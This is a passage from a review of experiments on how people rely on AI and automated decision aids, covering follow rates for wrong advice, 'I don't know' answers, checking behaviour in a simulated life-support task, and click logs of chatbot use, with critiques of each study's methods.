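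| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

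The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it hardly changed how often participants followed wrong advice. They followed right advice less often, so they were slightly more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong than when it was right. This reversal may be due to chance, because the time limit had no significant effect on how selectively people followed the chatbot. The paper's table also shows that participants with a time limit followed 72.3% of wrong advice, but its breakdown of the pooled data implies 80%, and the main text does not reconcile the two figures.

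Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles within 30 seconds when it was right, more than twice the unaided rate. When it was wrong, they solved 12.1%.

Payment and feedback had a much larger effect on whether participants followed the advice. Participants rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right advice. The change was mostly in sensitivity rather than general suspicion of the chatbot. This is Shaw and Nave's best evidence that participants had been accepting errors they could have caught. However, the effects of the money and the feedback can't be separated, because the same participants received both.

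Shaw and Nave also argue that belief in the chatbot's accuracy does not fully explain why participants followed it. They reason that feedback should have weakened that belief, yet participants who received feedback still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The argument would be stronger if participants had seen more errors. The chatbot was available for six puzzles and wrong on about three. If participants consulted it about half the time, as in the earlier experiments, they saw only one or two wrong answers. They learned of each error only after submitting their own answer, and may have put the first down to bad luck.

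Comparing accuracy with the unaided baseline gives a less encouraging picture of the incentives:

| | No chatbot | Wrong chatbot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

Participants with payment and feedback followed wrong advice less often, by 22 percentage points, but there is no sign that these incentives reduced the harm from wrong advice. Having a wrong chatbot reduced their right answers at least as much as it did for participants without the incentives. Those with incentives solved more puzzles by themselves, so they had more right answers to lose. The apparent increase in the loss could be due to chance, because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot.

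In the pooled data, participants who reported more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often. They answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have influenced their trust as well as the other way round. Participants who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, overruled wrong advice more often, possibly because they checked the advice more often or more effectively.

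### Willingness to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The main outcome was how often participants declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave, who scored answers as right or wrong, did not measure. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also request AI advice. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. After the first experiment, they stopped using the live model and showed one of three replies recorded earlier for each question.

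In the second experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could request advice. The share of questions declined also fell sharply in the first, third, fourth and fifth experiments. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically beside each question and the share fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for help.

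Participants with AI also gave fewer right answers. Across the last three experiments, in the conditions where answers had no effect on pay, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI were much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 without it.

Measuring only accuracy misses an important part of this change, because "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. The fourth experiment, with 843 people, illustrates the difference. When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. The share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

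| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI, nothing at stake | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, money at stake | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI, money at stake | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

When nothing was at stake, AI advice added 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. Of these, a net 30 replaced an "I don't know" and a net 17 replaced a right answer. The follow rate for wrong advice does not distinguish between the two, although they have different consequences. Someone who admits to not knowing has more reason to look the answer up or ask a colleague than someone who has accepted a wrong answer.

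A person's willingness to answer depends on how sure they feel and on how sure they think they need to be. Under the payment rule, someone who cares only about the money should answer when they think they are more likely right than wrong, so their threshold is 50%. Such a participant should decline if they are 30% sure that the uniform is red. If they then read that it is yellow and become 75% sure of that, they should answer, even though their threshold has not changed. Another participant might remain 30% sure but answer anyway because a ready-made reply is on the screen, which would mean that their threshold had dropped.

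Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent reply lowers the confidence people need before they will answer. The large rise in confidence fits a simpler explanation, that people believed what they read. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare how often people with and without AI decline to answer at the same level of confidence. But asking people to rate their confidence may itself encourage them to guess. In the experiment that asked for these ratings, participants without AI declined only 17% of the questions, far fewer than in the other experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating was the reason.

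They also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But delegating may still have been sensible if participants expected the tool to be reliable. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly, apart from one about a car. People who were used to chatbots that accurate could reasonably expect good advice on films.

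The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so participants who declined to answer were not always admitting ignorance. Some participants without AI may have been in a hurry, and those with AI could copy its reply almost as quickly as leaving a blank or typing at random.

Copying could also account for nearly all the right answers participants gave when the advice appeared automatically. Of the 18 recorded replies, one gave a colour for a cartoon turtle that the researchers accepted as right, and another described the team's uniform as white with blue trim, which was partly right. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the coders also accepted the uniform. Participants with automatic advice and nothing at stake scored 7.2%.

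Money made people slightly more careful. In the fourth experiment, it reduced requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy among participants with AI from 10.5% to 16.0%. They still lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. They did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up the films.

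### Recording an answer before the advice

Neither set of experiments recorded what participants thought before they saw the AI's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) recorded this for a visual task in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs with the AI's verdict visible from the start. For another 40 pairs, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it disagreed with them, and could then change their answer.

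Each set of 40 included three wrong AI verdicts, so there were 258 such cases per method across all participants. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Cases with a wrong AI verdict | Verdict shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Own first answer already matched the error | Not recorded | 66 (25.6%) |
| Switched to the error after seeing the verdict | Not recorded | 31 (12.0%) |
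| Final answer matched the error | 73 (28.3%) | 97 (37.6%) |

When participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, about two thirds of the final answers that matched the AI's errors were mistakes they had already made alone. Using these first answers as a rough baseline for the other method, participants made the AI's mistake in 25.6% of cases unaided and in 28.3% when they could see its verdict, so showing the verdict may have misled very few people on balance.

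Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.12% of all decisions to 0.90% when participants answered first. The comparison is misleading because the 2.12% includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway, and the 0.90% leaves them out. If both figures include every final answer that matched a wrong verdict, the share rises from 2.12% to 2.82%, as they also note. One possible reason is that participants who made the AI's mistake themselves saw no verdict and had no prompt to reconsider. They knew that the verdict appeared only when they disagreed with the AI, so they could take its absence as confirmation.

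Participants who had committed to a right answer switched in only 16% of cases when the AI wrongly contradicted them. Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have been much easier to sway. If the puzzles they consulted the chatbot about were of average difficulty, they would have solved about 46 of every 100 unaided, and 27 fewer when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of nearly 60%. The tasks differed, and the face-matching system gave no reasons for its verdicts, but part of the gap may come from the sequential protocol, which makes people think before they see any advice. People who have already answered may also be reluctant to back down, even when they should. When the AI rightly contradicted a wrong answer, the face-matching participants kept that answer 41% of the time.

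In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it on 27% of the pairs and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. The researchers infer that people ask when they can't decide. Shaw and Nave's participants may have opened the chat for the same reason. If so, a follow rate based only on trials where people consulted the AI measures their behavior when they are least certain and have the least basis for overruling the advice.

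A third experiment, with 77 people, recorded behavior closer to checking the advice. Participants always saw the AI's verdict and could press a key to see how similar it rated the two faces. They did so for 12.0% of the pairs when the verdict was right and 19.9% when it was wrong, so some of them apparently suspected that the verdict was wrong before they decided. The rating was little use to them, however. When the verdict was right, people who looked at the rating did worse than people who did not, probably because they were already doubtful and the rating did not resolve their doubts.

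### Rare errors and longer use

Planting errors at a high rate lets researchers collect many responses to wrong advice in a short experiment. In Shaw and Nave's study, 238 people answered seven puzzles each and consulted the chatbot about 440 times on puzzles where it gave a wrong answer. Kokje and colleagues kept their system's natural error rate of 7.5% and acknowledge that they may have had too few wrong verdicts to detect some effects.

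It is hard to say how people would treat the same errors if they were rare. Participants who catch one bad answer may become wary of the next, so an experiment full of errors could make people seem more careful than they are with a system that seldom fails. But people may also be less careful in an experiment than at work, where a mistake could cost them more than 10 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as sharply when the advice is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement, because people would be giving right answers instead of saying "I don't know".

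These experiments also took place in single sessions, and participants brought habits from other chatbots. A person who copied the first wrong answer they saw might have stopped checking AI advice months earlier or never checked it at all.

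## Laboratory studies that record what people check before accepting advice

To find out whether people check advice, researchers need a task in which checking can be recorded. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft life-support system for this in several experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two of these experiments in detail. The researchers recorded which pieces of evidence each person opened before accepting the advice, which the puzzle and film experiments did not do. The decision aids were older rule-based systems that displayed a short diagnosis and could not answer questions about it, so the results may not carry over fully to chatbots.

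### A task in which every check takes a click

The simulated system keeps the air in a space capsule within safe limits. It has five subsystems, for oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Now and then a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and a red alarm lights up. The participant, who plays the operator, then has to find the cause and send the matching repair order. If the order is right, the light turns green after a minute. If it is wrong, the light stays red and the operator has to keep the subsystem stable by hand until the right repair is finished.

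An automated aid displays a diagnosis together with the alarm. The operator can verify it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the recent past, but each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The computer can therefore log every reading the operator opens between the alarm and the repair order. Operators also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random about twice a minute. These tasks compete with checking for the operator's attention, and complacency tends to appear under those conditions.

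Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings an operator needs to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, and faults of medium complexity require three or four. The most complex faults require two readings and two interventions in the system, because two possible faults look alike until the operator changes something. The researchers call these the necessary steps and distinguish them from a wider set of "relevant" readings, which also includes useful but dispensable ones. An operator who opens two of three necessary readings has completed 67% of the check for that fault.

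### Fewer clicks without less protection

The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses. One aid gave only the diagnosis, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out those actions itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. All participants spent a first session of four and a half hours learning the system and its faults, and passed a test on them. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

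On the second day, participants worked through five 40-minute blocks. The aids were available in the second, third and fourth blocks. They correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then misdiagnosed one more at the end of the fourth block.

During the run of correct diagnoses, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings, but they still completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average, with no significant change from block to block. They had learned which readings they could skip. Tracking only the number of relevant readings opened would therefore have wrongly suggested that their checking was getting worse. Manzey and colleagues call this change an optimisation, which seems right, since a person who knows that two readings are enough to check a diagnosis gains very little from opening a fifth.

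Participants checked somewhat less thoroughly when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the most complex. People with the most automated aid fell short mainly on the complex faults. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions, perhaps because their aid acted on the system for them at all other times.

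That group also sent correct repair orders sooner, after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. Manzey and colleagues infer that the group accepted the diagnosis more quickly. But part of the gap may be because operators with the most automated aid only had to confirm the diagnosis, while those in the other two groups had to choose the repair from a menu.

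### Opening every reading and missing the error

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. This rate did not differ significantly among the three aids. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly, so at most one person (7%) made this error unaided. This makes the result easier to interpret than that of the widget puzzles, where people working alone got more than half of the answers wrong.

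The unaided group had more practice diagnosing faults by then, so the comparison may slightly favor that group. But when the aided participants had to work without their aids in the final block, soon after the wrong diagnosis, they identified faults about as accurately as they had in the first block. This suggests that most of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis could probably have caught the error.

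Of the 18 people who did not catch the error, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong, and 7 had skipped something necessary before sending the repair order. If all 24 people who caught the error had also checked everything, complete checks failed in 11 of 35 cases, or 31%. If some of the 24 had skipped a step, the failure rate was higher. Opening every necessary reading therefore gave rather poor protection against an error that the readings plainly contradicted.

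Manzey and colleagues then measured how long people spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was right, people who would later accept its error spent about as long as those who would catch it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace.

This slowing may reflect the discovery of the error rather than more attentive checking, because a person who notices a reading that doesn't fit will stop to think about it. Before the error, time per reading did not distinguish the two groups, so a supervisor could not have used it to identify the people at risk. Either the groups had been equally attentive until then, or time per reading is too crude a measure to reveal a difference. Each participant saw only one wrong diagnosis, so a person who always skims would look the same in the results as one whose attention lapsed at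 that moment.

### Three routes to a commission error

One aim of the second experiment was to find out what people had taken in from the readings they opened. The 88 participants, all engineering students, used the most automated aid. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened and how the critical readings related to one another, and compared the answers with the log.

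Eleven people had followed the wrong diagnosis, by three different routes:

| Route | Evidence from the log and the questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Did not open everything necessary | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | Opened everything necessary but could not correctly report it | 4 |
| Discounting | Opened everything, knew of the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

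Of the four participants who checked the readings but missed the contradiction, three reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right. The flow was actually much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall the critical relation between them. The one participant who knew of the contradiction gave no clear reason for ignoring it. Of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

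Manzey and colleagues compare looking without seeing to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's mode but still made errors about which mode it was in.

The four participants may instead have seen the low nitrogen flow and misremembered it. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may fill a gap in memory with the reading that fits it. Those who caught the error had good reason to dwell on the reading that revealed it, so they would remember it better even if everyone had looked equally hard at first. The recall questions alone can't rule this out. The timing data from the first experiment don't depend on memory, and they also suggest that many people who opened the contradictory readings never noticed a problem.

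The first route also includes different behaviors. A person who opens three of four necessary readings counts as incomplete, and so does one who opens none. Some of the six may have forgotten a step, while others may have decided that the aid was good enough, but the log does not record their reasons.

An experiment with an earlier version of the simulation gave a different mix of results. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that 74% of the 23 participants analysed followed a wrong diagnosis. The table counts a check as complete if the person opened all the evidence needed to expose the error.

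| | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, after an incomplete check | Of these, after a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 | 18 of 42 (43%) | 39% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2 | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 55% | 45% |

The follow rates vary greatly, even though the studies used similar students and nearly the same task. Training may explain some of the variation. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a conference paper on the second experiment, reports that participants had to pass a 45-minute practical test to take part. (The two papers describe the same data, so the later one is not a replication.) Half of the participants in that experiment had also seen the aid fail earlier in the session. Chance must explain some of the variation too, because the groups were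 so small. The percentages for each route are too unstable to apply elsewhere, but people accepted errors after complete checks in all three experiments.

Bahner and colleagues also found an early warning sign that Manzey and colleagues did not. During the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was correct, the people who would follow the wrong diagnosis that came later opened 49% of the relevant readings. Those who would catch it opened 89%, but there were only six of them.

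Checking didn't change significantly across the nine faults, so the low checkers did not drift to that level during the test. Their checking had either declined earlier, possibly in training, where the aid's diagnoses were always correct, or had always been low. Determining which would require a record of how they checked at the very beginning, which the study doesn't have.

### What changes after a first failure

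Manzey and colleagues designed their second experiment mainly to see how experience with an aid changes the way people use it. They assigned participants at random to four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and two received 20. Within each pair, one group also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks of work, whatever the real length, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

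| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

People who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its next error. The effect is large, but it comes from a difference of only seven people. Manzey and colleagues report a significant chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.049 for the same numbers, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

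An early failure also made people check more. While the aid was right, those who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took before accepting a diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that the more complete checking reduced the risk of following a wrong diagnosis. This is plausible, but the counts support it less than they seem to. The paper compares checking only between the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, where nearly equal numbers of people, three and two, followed the final error. Most of the difference in errors came from the groups with five correct diagnoses, for which the paper doesn't compare checking. An early failure may have protected people in those groups by making them open more readings. It may equally have made them pay more attention to the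 same readings, or made them more willing to believe that the aid could be wrong.

Bahner and colleagues report that seeing an automated aid fail helps people only with failures of the same kind. Their aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and all participants were told that it might fail. For about half of them, it also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training, though its diagnoses were always correct. In the test that followed, this group monitored the system more closely between alarms, opening 19.1 readings per minute compared with 14.4 for the others. When the alarm first failed in the test, 18.2% of this group missed the fault, compared with 80% of the others.

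One such experience was apparently enough for the others to catch up, whereas a verbal warning had helped them much less. At the next missed alarm, their rate of missed faults fell to 22.2%, close to the 18.2% in the group trained on failures.

Yet none of this made people more careful with diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and they followed the wrong one about equally often. By then, both groups had also gone through two missed alarms in the test. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the training included wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. This led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly but not to watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn that a particular function is unreliable, not that the whole system is. If the same holds for chatbots, someone who catches one inventing a reference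 may start to check references but still trust its arithmetic.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that helps clinicians prescribe drugs, gives a less positive view of exposure to failures as a remedy. It lists this among several interventions that have had little success so far, along with training about automation bias and prompts to verify. The two positions differ only slightly. In the life-support experiments, the failure occurred in an otherwise uneventful session, at most a few hours before its effect was tested, and people who had seen one still followed 4.5% of wrong diagnoses.

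### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues based the second experiment on a theory that two feedback loops change how much people check as they gain experience with an aid. In the first, the aid gives good advice, so the person trusts it more and checks less. If the aid is reliable, this does no harm, and the saved effort acts as a reward, so the person checks even less the next time. The researchers liken this to what others have called "learned carelessness". In the second loop, the aid fails, trust drops and the person goes back to checking. They expected the second loop to be stronger, because earlier studies had found that a single failure can damage trust considerably.

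The first loop is essentially the hypothesis from the beginning of this report with a mechanism added. It predicts that trust rises and checking falls over a run of correct advice, and that the longer the run lasts, the more likely people become to follow an error.

Only trust changed as predicted. In the group with 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, ratings of trust on a ten-point scale rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below their starting level. In the matching group with an early failure, trust dropped at once and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It then recovered slowly, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for one wrong one.

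The share of necessary readings that people checked did not change significantly in either group over the four blocks. People who had seen no failure trusted the aid more and more while checking about as much as before. Those who had seen an early failure regained much of their trust but continued to check almost everything. Measuring only trust would have wrongly suggested that checking had changed in both groups.

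The third prediction had the least support. Across the four groups, six people followed the final error after five correct diagnoses and five did so after 20. Among those with no early failure, six followed it after the shorter run and three after the longer one, though such small numbers may well differ by chance. Manzey and colleagues write that both loops determined how much people checked and how likely they were to err. They have some evidence for the second loop, but the only sign of reduced checking for the first is the fall in useful but unnecessary readings in the first experiment, which looks more like skill than carelessness.

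The sessions were too short for this result to refute the loop. Suppose each correct diagnosis made people 0.1% less likely to open a necessary reading. Someone who began by opening 97% of them would open 95% after 20 diagnoses, a change that an experiment of this size could easily miss. After 1,000 diagnoses, they would open 36%. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years, a span that only studies of repeated use can cover.

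The participants also had unusual reasons to continue checking. They had just spent hours learning how to check, the researchers had told them to do it, and they knew that the aid was imperfect. Knowing that the aid was imperfect may matter most, judging by *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* (Starke and Baber, 2020). Starke and Baber asked 36 people to detect financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important sources of information. Some participants learned that the system was 100% reliable, some that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and some learned nothing about its reliability.

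Only participants who believed the system was 100% reliable followed it systematically. They looked at half as many sources as before and decided in half the time, and their median accuracy rose to 100%. In the other three groups, the system made no difference to most measures of where people looked, and their decisions were less accurate than the system's. With about nine people per group, these results are rough, but they suggest that participants cut back sharply on checking when they had no reason to expect an error, and hardly at all when they had some reason, even if errors were rare.

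Cutting back was also right, since checking has no benefit when advice is never wrong. The people who looked at half the sources were not over-relying, even though they showed the drop in checking expected from the first loop. Starke and Baber told people how reliable the system was, but chatbot users have to judge this for themselves, and a long run of good answers could lead them to treat a system that is right 98% of the time as one that is always right.

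*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Participants reported that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile, which fits the beginning of the first loop. They also adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task, so some of the reduction was deliberate. Because these are self-reports, they can't establish how much less anyone actually checked.

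*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) also provides some evidence on the second loop, using a present-day AI assistant. People answered questions about videos over three rounds and could ask the assistant, which was helpful in the first round and deceptive in the second. Between these rounds, the share of cases in which someone asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Practice may account for part of the rise, since the deceptive round came after the helpful one.

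So errors seem to have prompted only a minority of people to check. Meanwhile, direct reliance grew. For short videos, 15% more participants went straight to the assistant without watching the part that contained the answer, and for long videos, 17% more did. In the life-support task, a red light stayed on after a wrong repair, so nobody could overlook the error for long, but nothing alerted participants to a deceptive answer about a video. The second loop can restore checking only if people find out that the advice was wrong.

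### Clicks, seconds and attention

Researchers can use a click log to tell people who skipped part of a check from those who completed it, which they can't do from final answers. But the log doesn't establish that anyone paid attention, and the number of clicks can hold steady after people stop taking in what they open. A drop in clicks can also mislead, because it may mean that people have learned which readings they can skip.

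People working with AI agents can also stay active without paying attention. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described knowing what the final result should be while "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving", and said that even a long interaction could be mindless. Other participants reported becoming less involved without noticing it at the time, which limits what researchers can learn by asking people whether they are paying attention.

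Two measures of how carefully people check advice may disagree. *Check the box!* describes a simulated hiring task with an AI system, in which the researchers logged time spent, clicks and pages visited to measure how intensively people verified the system's output. One group had learned that the system could make errors. On one level of the information about applicants, this group clicked more than the control group, 33.3 times on average against 27.5, but spent about half as long there, 121 seconds against 234. The two measures therefore conflict on whether the warning made people more careful at that level. On the more detailed pages below, the warned group both clicked more and stayed longer, so they may have moved quickly past the overview to reach the evidence. Individual times varied so widely that the averages are only a rough guide.

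Of the measures in these experiments, the questions about what people had just seen come closest to measuring attention itself, but they are also the hardest to use in ordinary work. Manzey and colleagues could ask them only once, after the final decision, because once participants expect a quiz on the readings, they study them more closely.

The researchers knew exactly which two, three or four readings would expose each error, so they could tell a complete check from an incomplete one. Such a list is rare outside the laboratory. None exists for a chatbot's summary of a contract or its advice about a rash, so anyone who studies records of chatbot use must first decide which actions count as checking.

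## Records of how people work with chatbots

Chatbot users have no fixed set of readings to open, so several research groups have recorded whatever they do and looked for behaviour that is more common among those who accept errors.

### Logging every click, paste and pause

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people from two universities to work with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give wrong information. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and the chatbot defended its errors if questioned.

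| Task | Planted errors | Over-reliance score | Usable logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with reasons | How much worse the participant ranked items with the chatbot than without it, rescaled across participants | 62 |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appear in the summary | 70 |
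| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that appear in the plan | 60 |

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and any pause of more than three seconds. The researchers then analysed the recordings in five steps:

1. They cut each recording into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.
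2. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, to turn the actions in each window into 64 numbers. Windows with similar actions get similar numbers.
3. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar windows, which gave 154 clusters across the three tasks and six window lengths.
4. They split the data into a training set and a test set, and kept the 54 clusters whose over-reliance scores were similar in both.
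5. They compared the scores in each of these clusters with the scores of all other windows from the same task. In 18 clusters, the scores were significantly higher or lower.

To interpret the clusters, they looked at the 20 most typical windows in each and read what participants had written about their strategies. They describe five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | With high over-reliance scores | With low over-reliance scores |
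|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolling through the task page near the start, with pauses |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Switching pages for each item ranked | Reading the reply, then ranking many items in a row |
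| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast scrolling, then copying or pasting a long text | Small movements, clicks, typing and deleting |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting in the chat | Not found |

Pasting without editing, which looks like accepting advice unread, is linked with the score partly because people who paste more text take in more planted errors. Someone who pastes six paragraphs of travel advice would probably score higher than someone who pastes one, even if both caught the same proportion of the errors they pasted.

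The hesitation pattern is the most surprising, because the nine people who showed it had begun to question the advice. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", and one reported disagreeing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants sensed a problem but failed to consult outside sources, although the ranking task did not allow them. Participants could only think it over or ask the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its answer. The nine seem to have thought critically about the advice, at least for a while, and still accepted errors.

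### One score for hundreds of windows

Each participant has one over-reliance score per task, and every 60-second window of the recording from that task has that score. A 15-minute recording contains about 840 overlapping windows. If someone's summary kept eight of the eleven false facts, all 840 windows have the same high score, including any in which the person was reading carefully. The analysis can therefore show which behaviour is more common among people who ended up with many errors, but not what they were doing when they accepted one.

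The overlap also makes the statistics look stronger than they are. The significance tests appear to count windows rather than people, and they found that 18 of the 54 clusters differed significantly from the rest. Chance alone would produce about three if every window were an independent observation. But neighbouring windows share up to 59 of their 60 seconds, and many windows in a cluster can come from a few people. The cluster of people who kept switching back to the chatbot contained only seven people.

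Another problem is that Liu and colleagues used the test set to help narrow 154 clusters to 54. One of their criteria, which they call "predictive capability", required a cluster's average score in the training set to be within 0.15 of its average in the test set. They therefore had no fresh data left to test their choice of clusters.

None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks, and only one, reading the task first, appeared in two. It is therefore hard to say what a monitor should look for in a fourth task, such as writing a legal letter.

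The thinking behind the patterns is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues link frequent pasting to fast, intuitive thinking and careful editing to slow, analytical thinking, but they did not measure thinking directly. In pilot tests, participants asked to think aloud either stopped talking or found it added to their mental load. Frequent pasting may be a sensible response to a deadline, since the researchers had made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish in time. They had also told participants to use it.

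Liu and colleagues did not show that any pattern predicts an error before the participant accepts it. They write that they have too little data to build a predictive model and that their scores, which come from final answers, cannot capture changes during a task. To test for prediction, they would need to know when each error entered the participant's answer. The features they analysed include the length of pasted text but not its content.

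Whether people read the task first is the best candidate for an early sign, because this reading typically occurred about 17 seconds after the start. In the summary task, it probably included reading the article, which people had to do to notice that the chatbot had altered a fact. But scrolling is weak evidence of reading, and the study does not report how well a lack of scrolling would have identified the people who later accepted errors.

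### How much work people hand over

Frequent pasting may simply mean that a person has handed much of the work to the AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure this by estimating how much more the person would have had to do without it. They recorded 40 freelance developers building web applications with AI tools of their choice. Software turned the keystrokes, clicks and screenshots into a list of steps, such as editing a layout or testing a timer. A language model, GPT-5.2, then identified the steps that involved AI and replaced each one with the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the real workflow has n steps and the estimated unaided workflow has m, then

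Offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a developer builds a feature in ten steps, two of them with AI. The model estimates that an average person would have needed four steps to replace the first AI step and eight to replace the second. Without AI, the workflow would have 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 steps, so the score is (20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.5, meaning the AI saved half the steps.

The estimates seem reasonable, if rough. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the replacement steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility. For four short programming tasks, the estimated workflows resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of people doing the other three. The score fell when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps from a workflow, and stayed about the same when they made the estimate with a different model.

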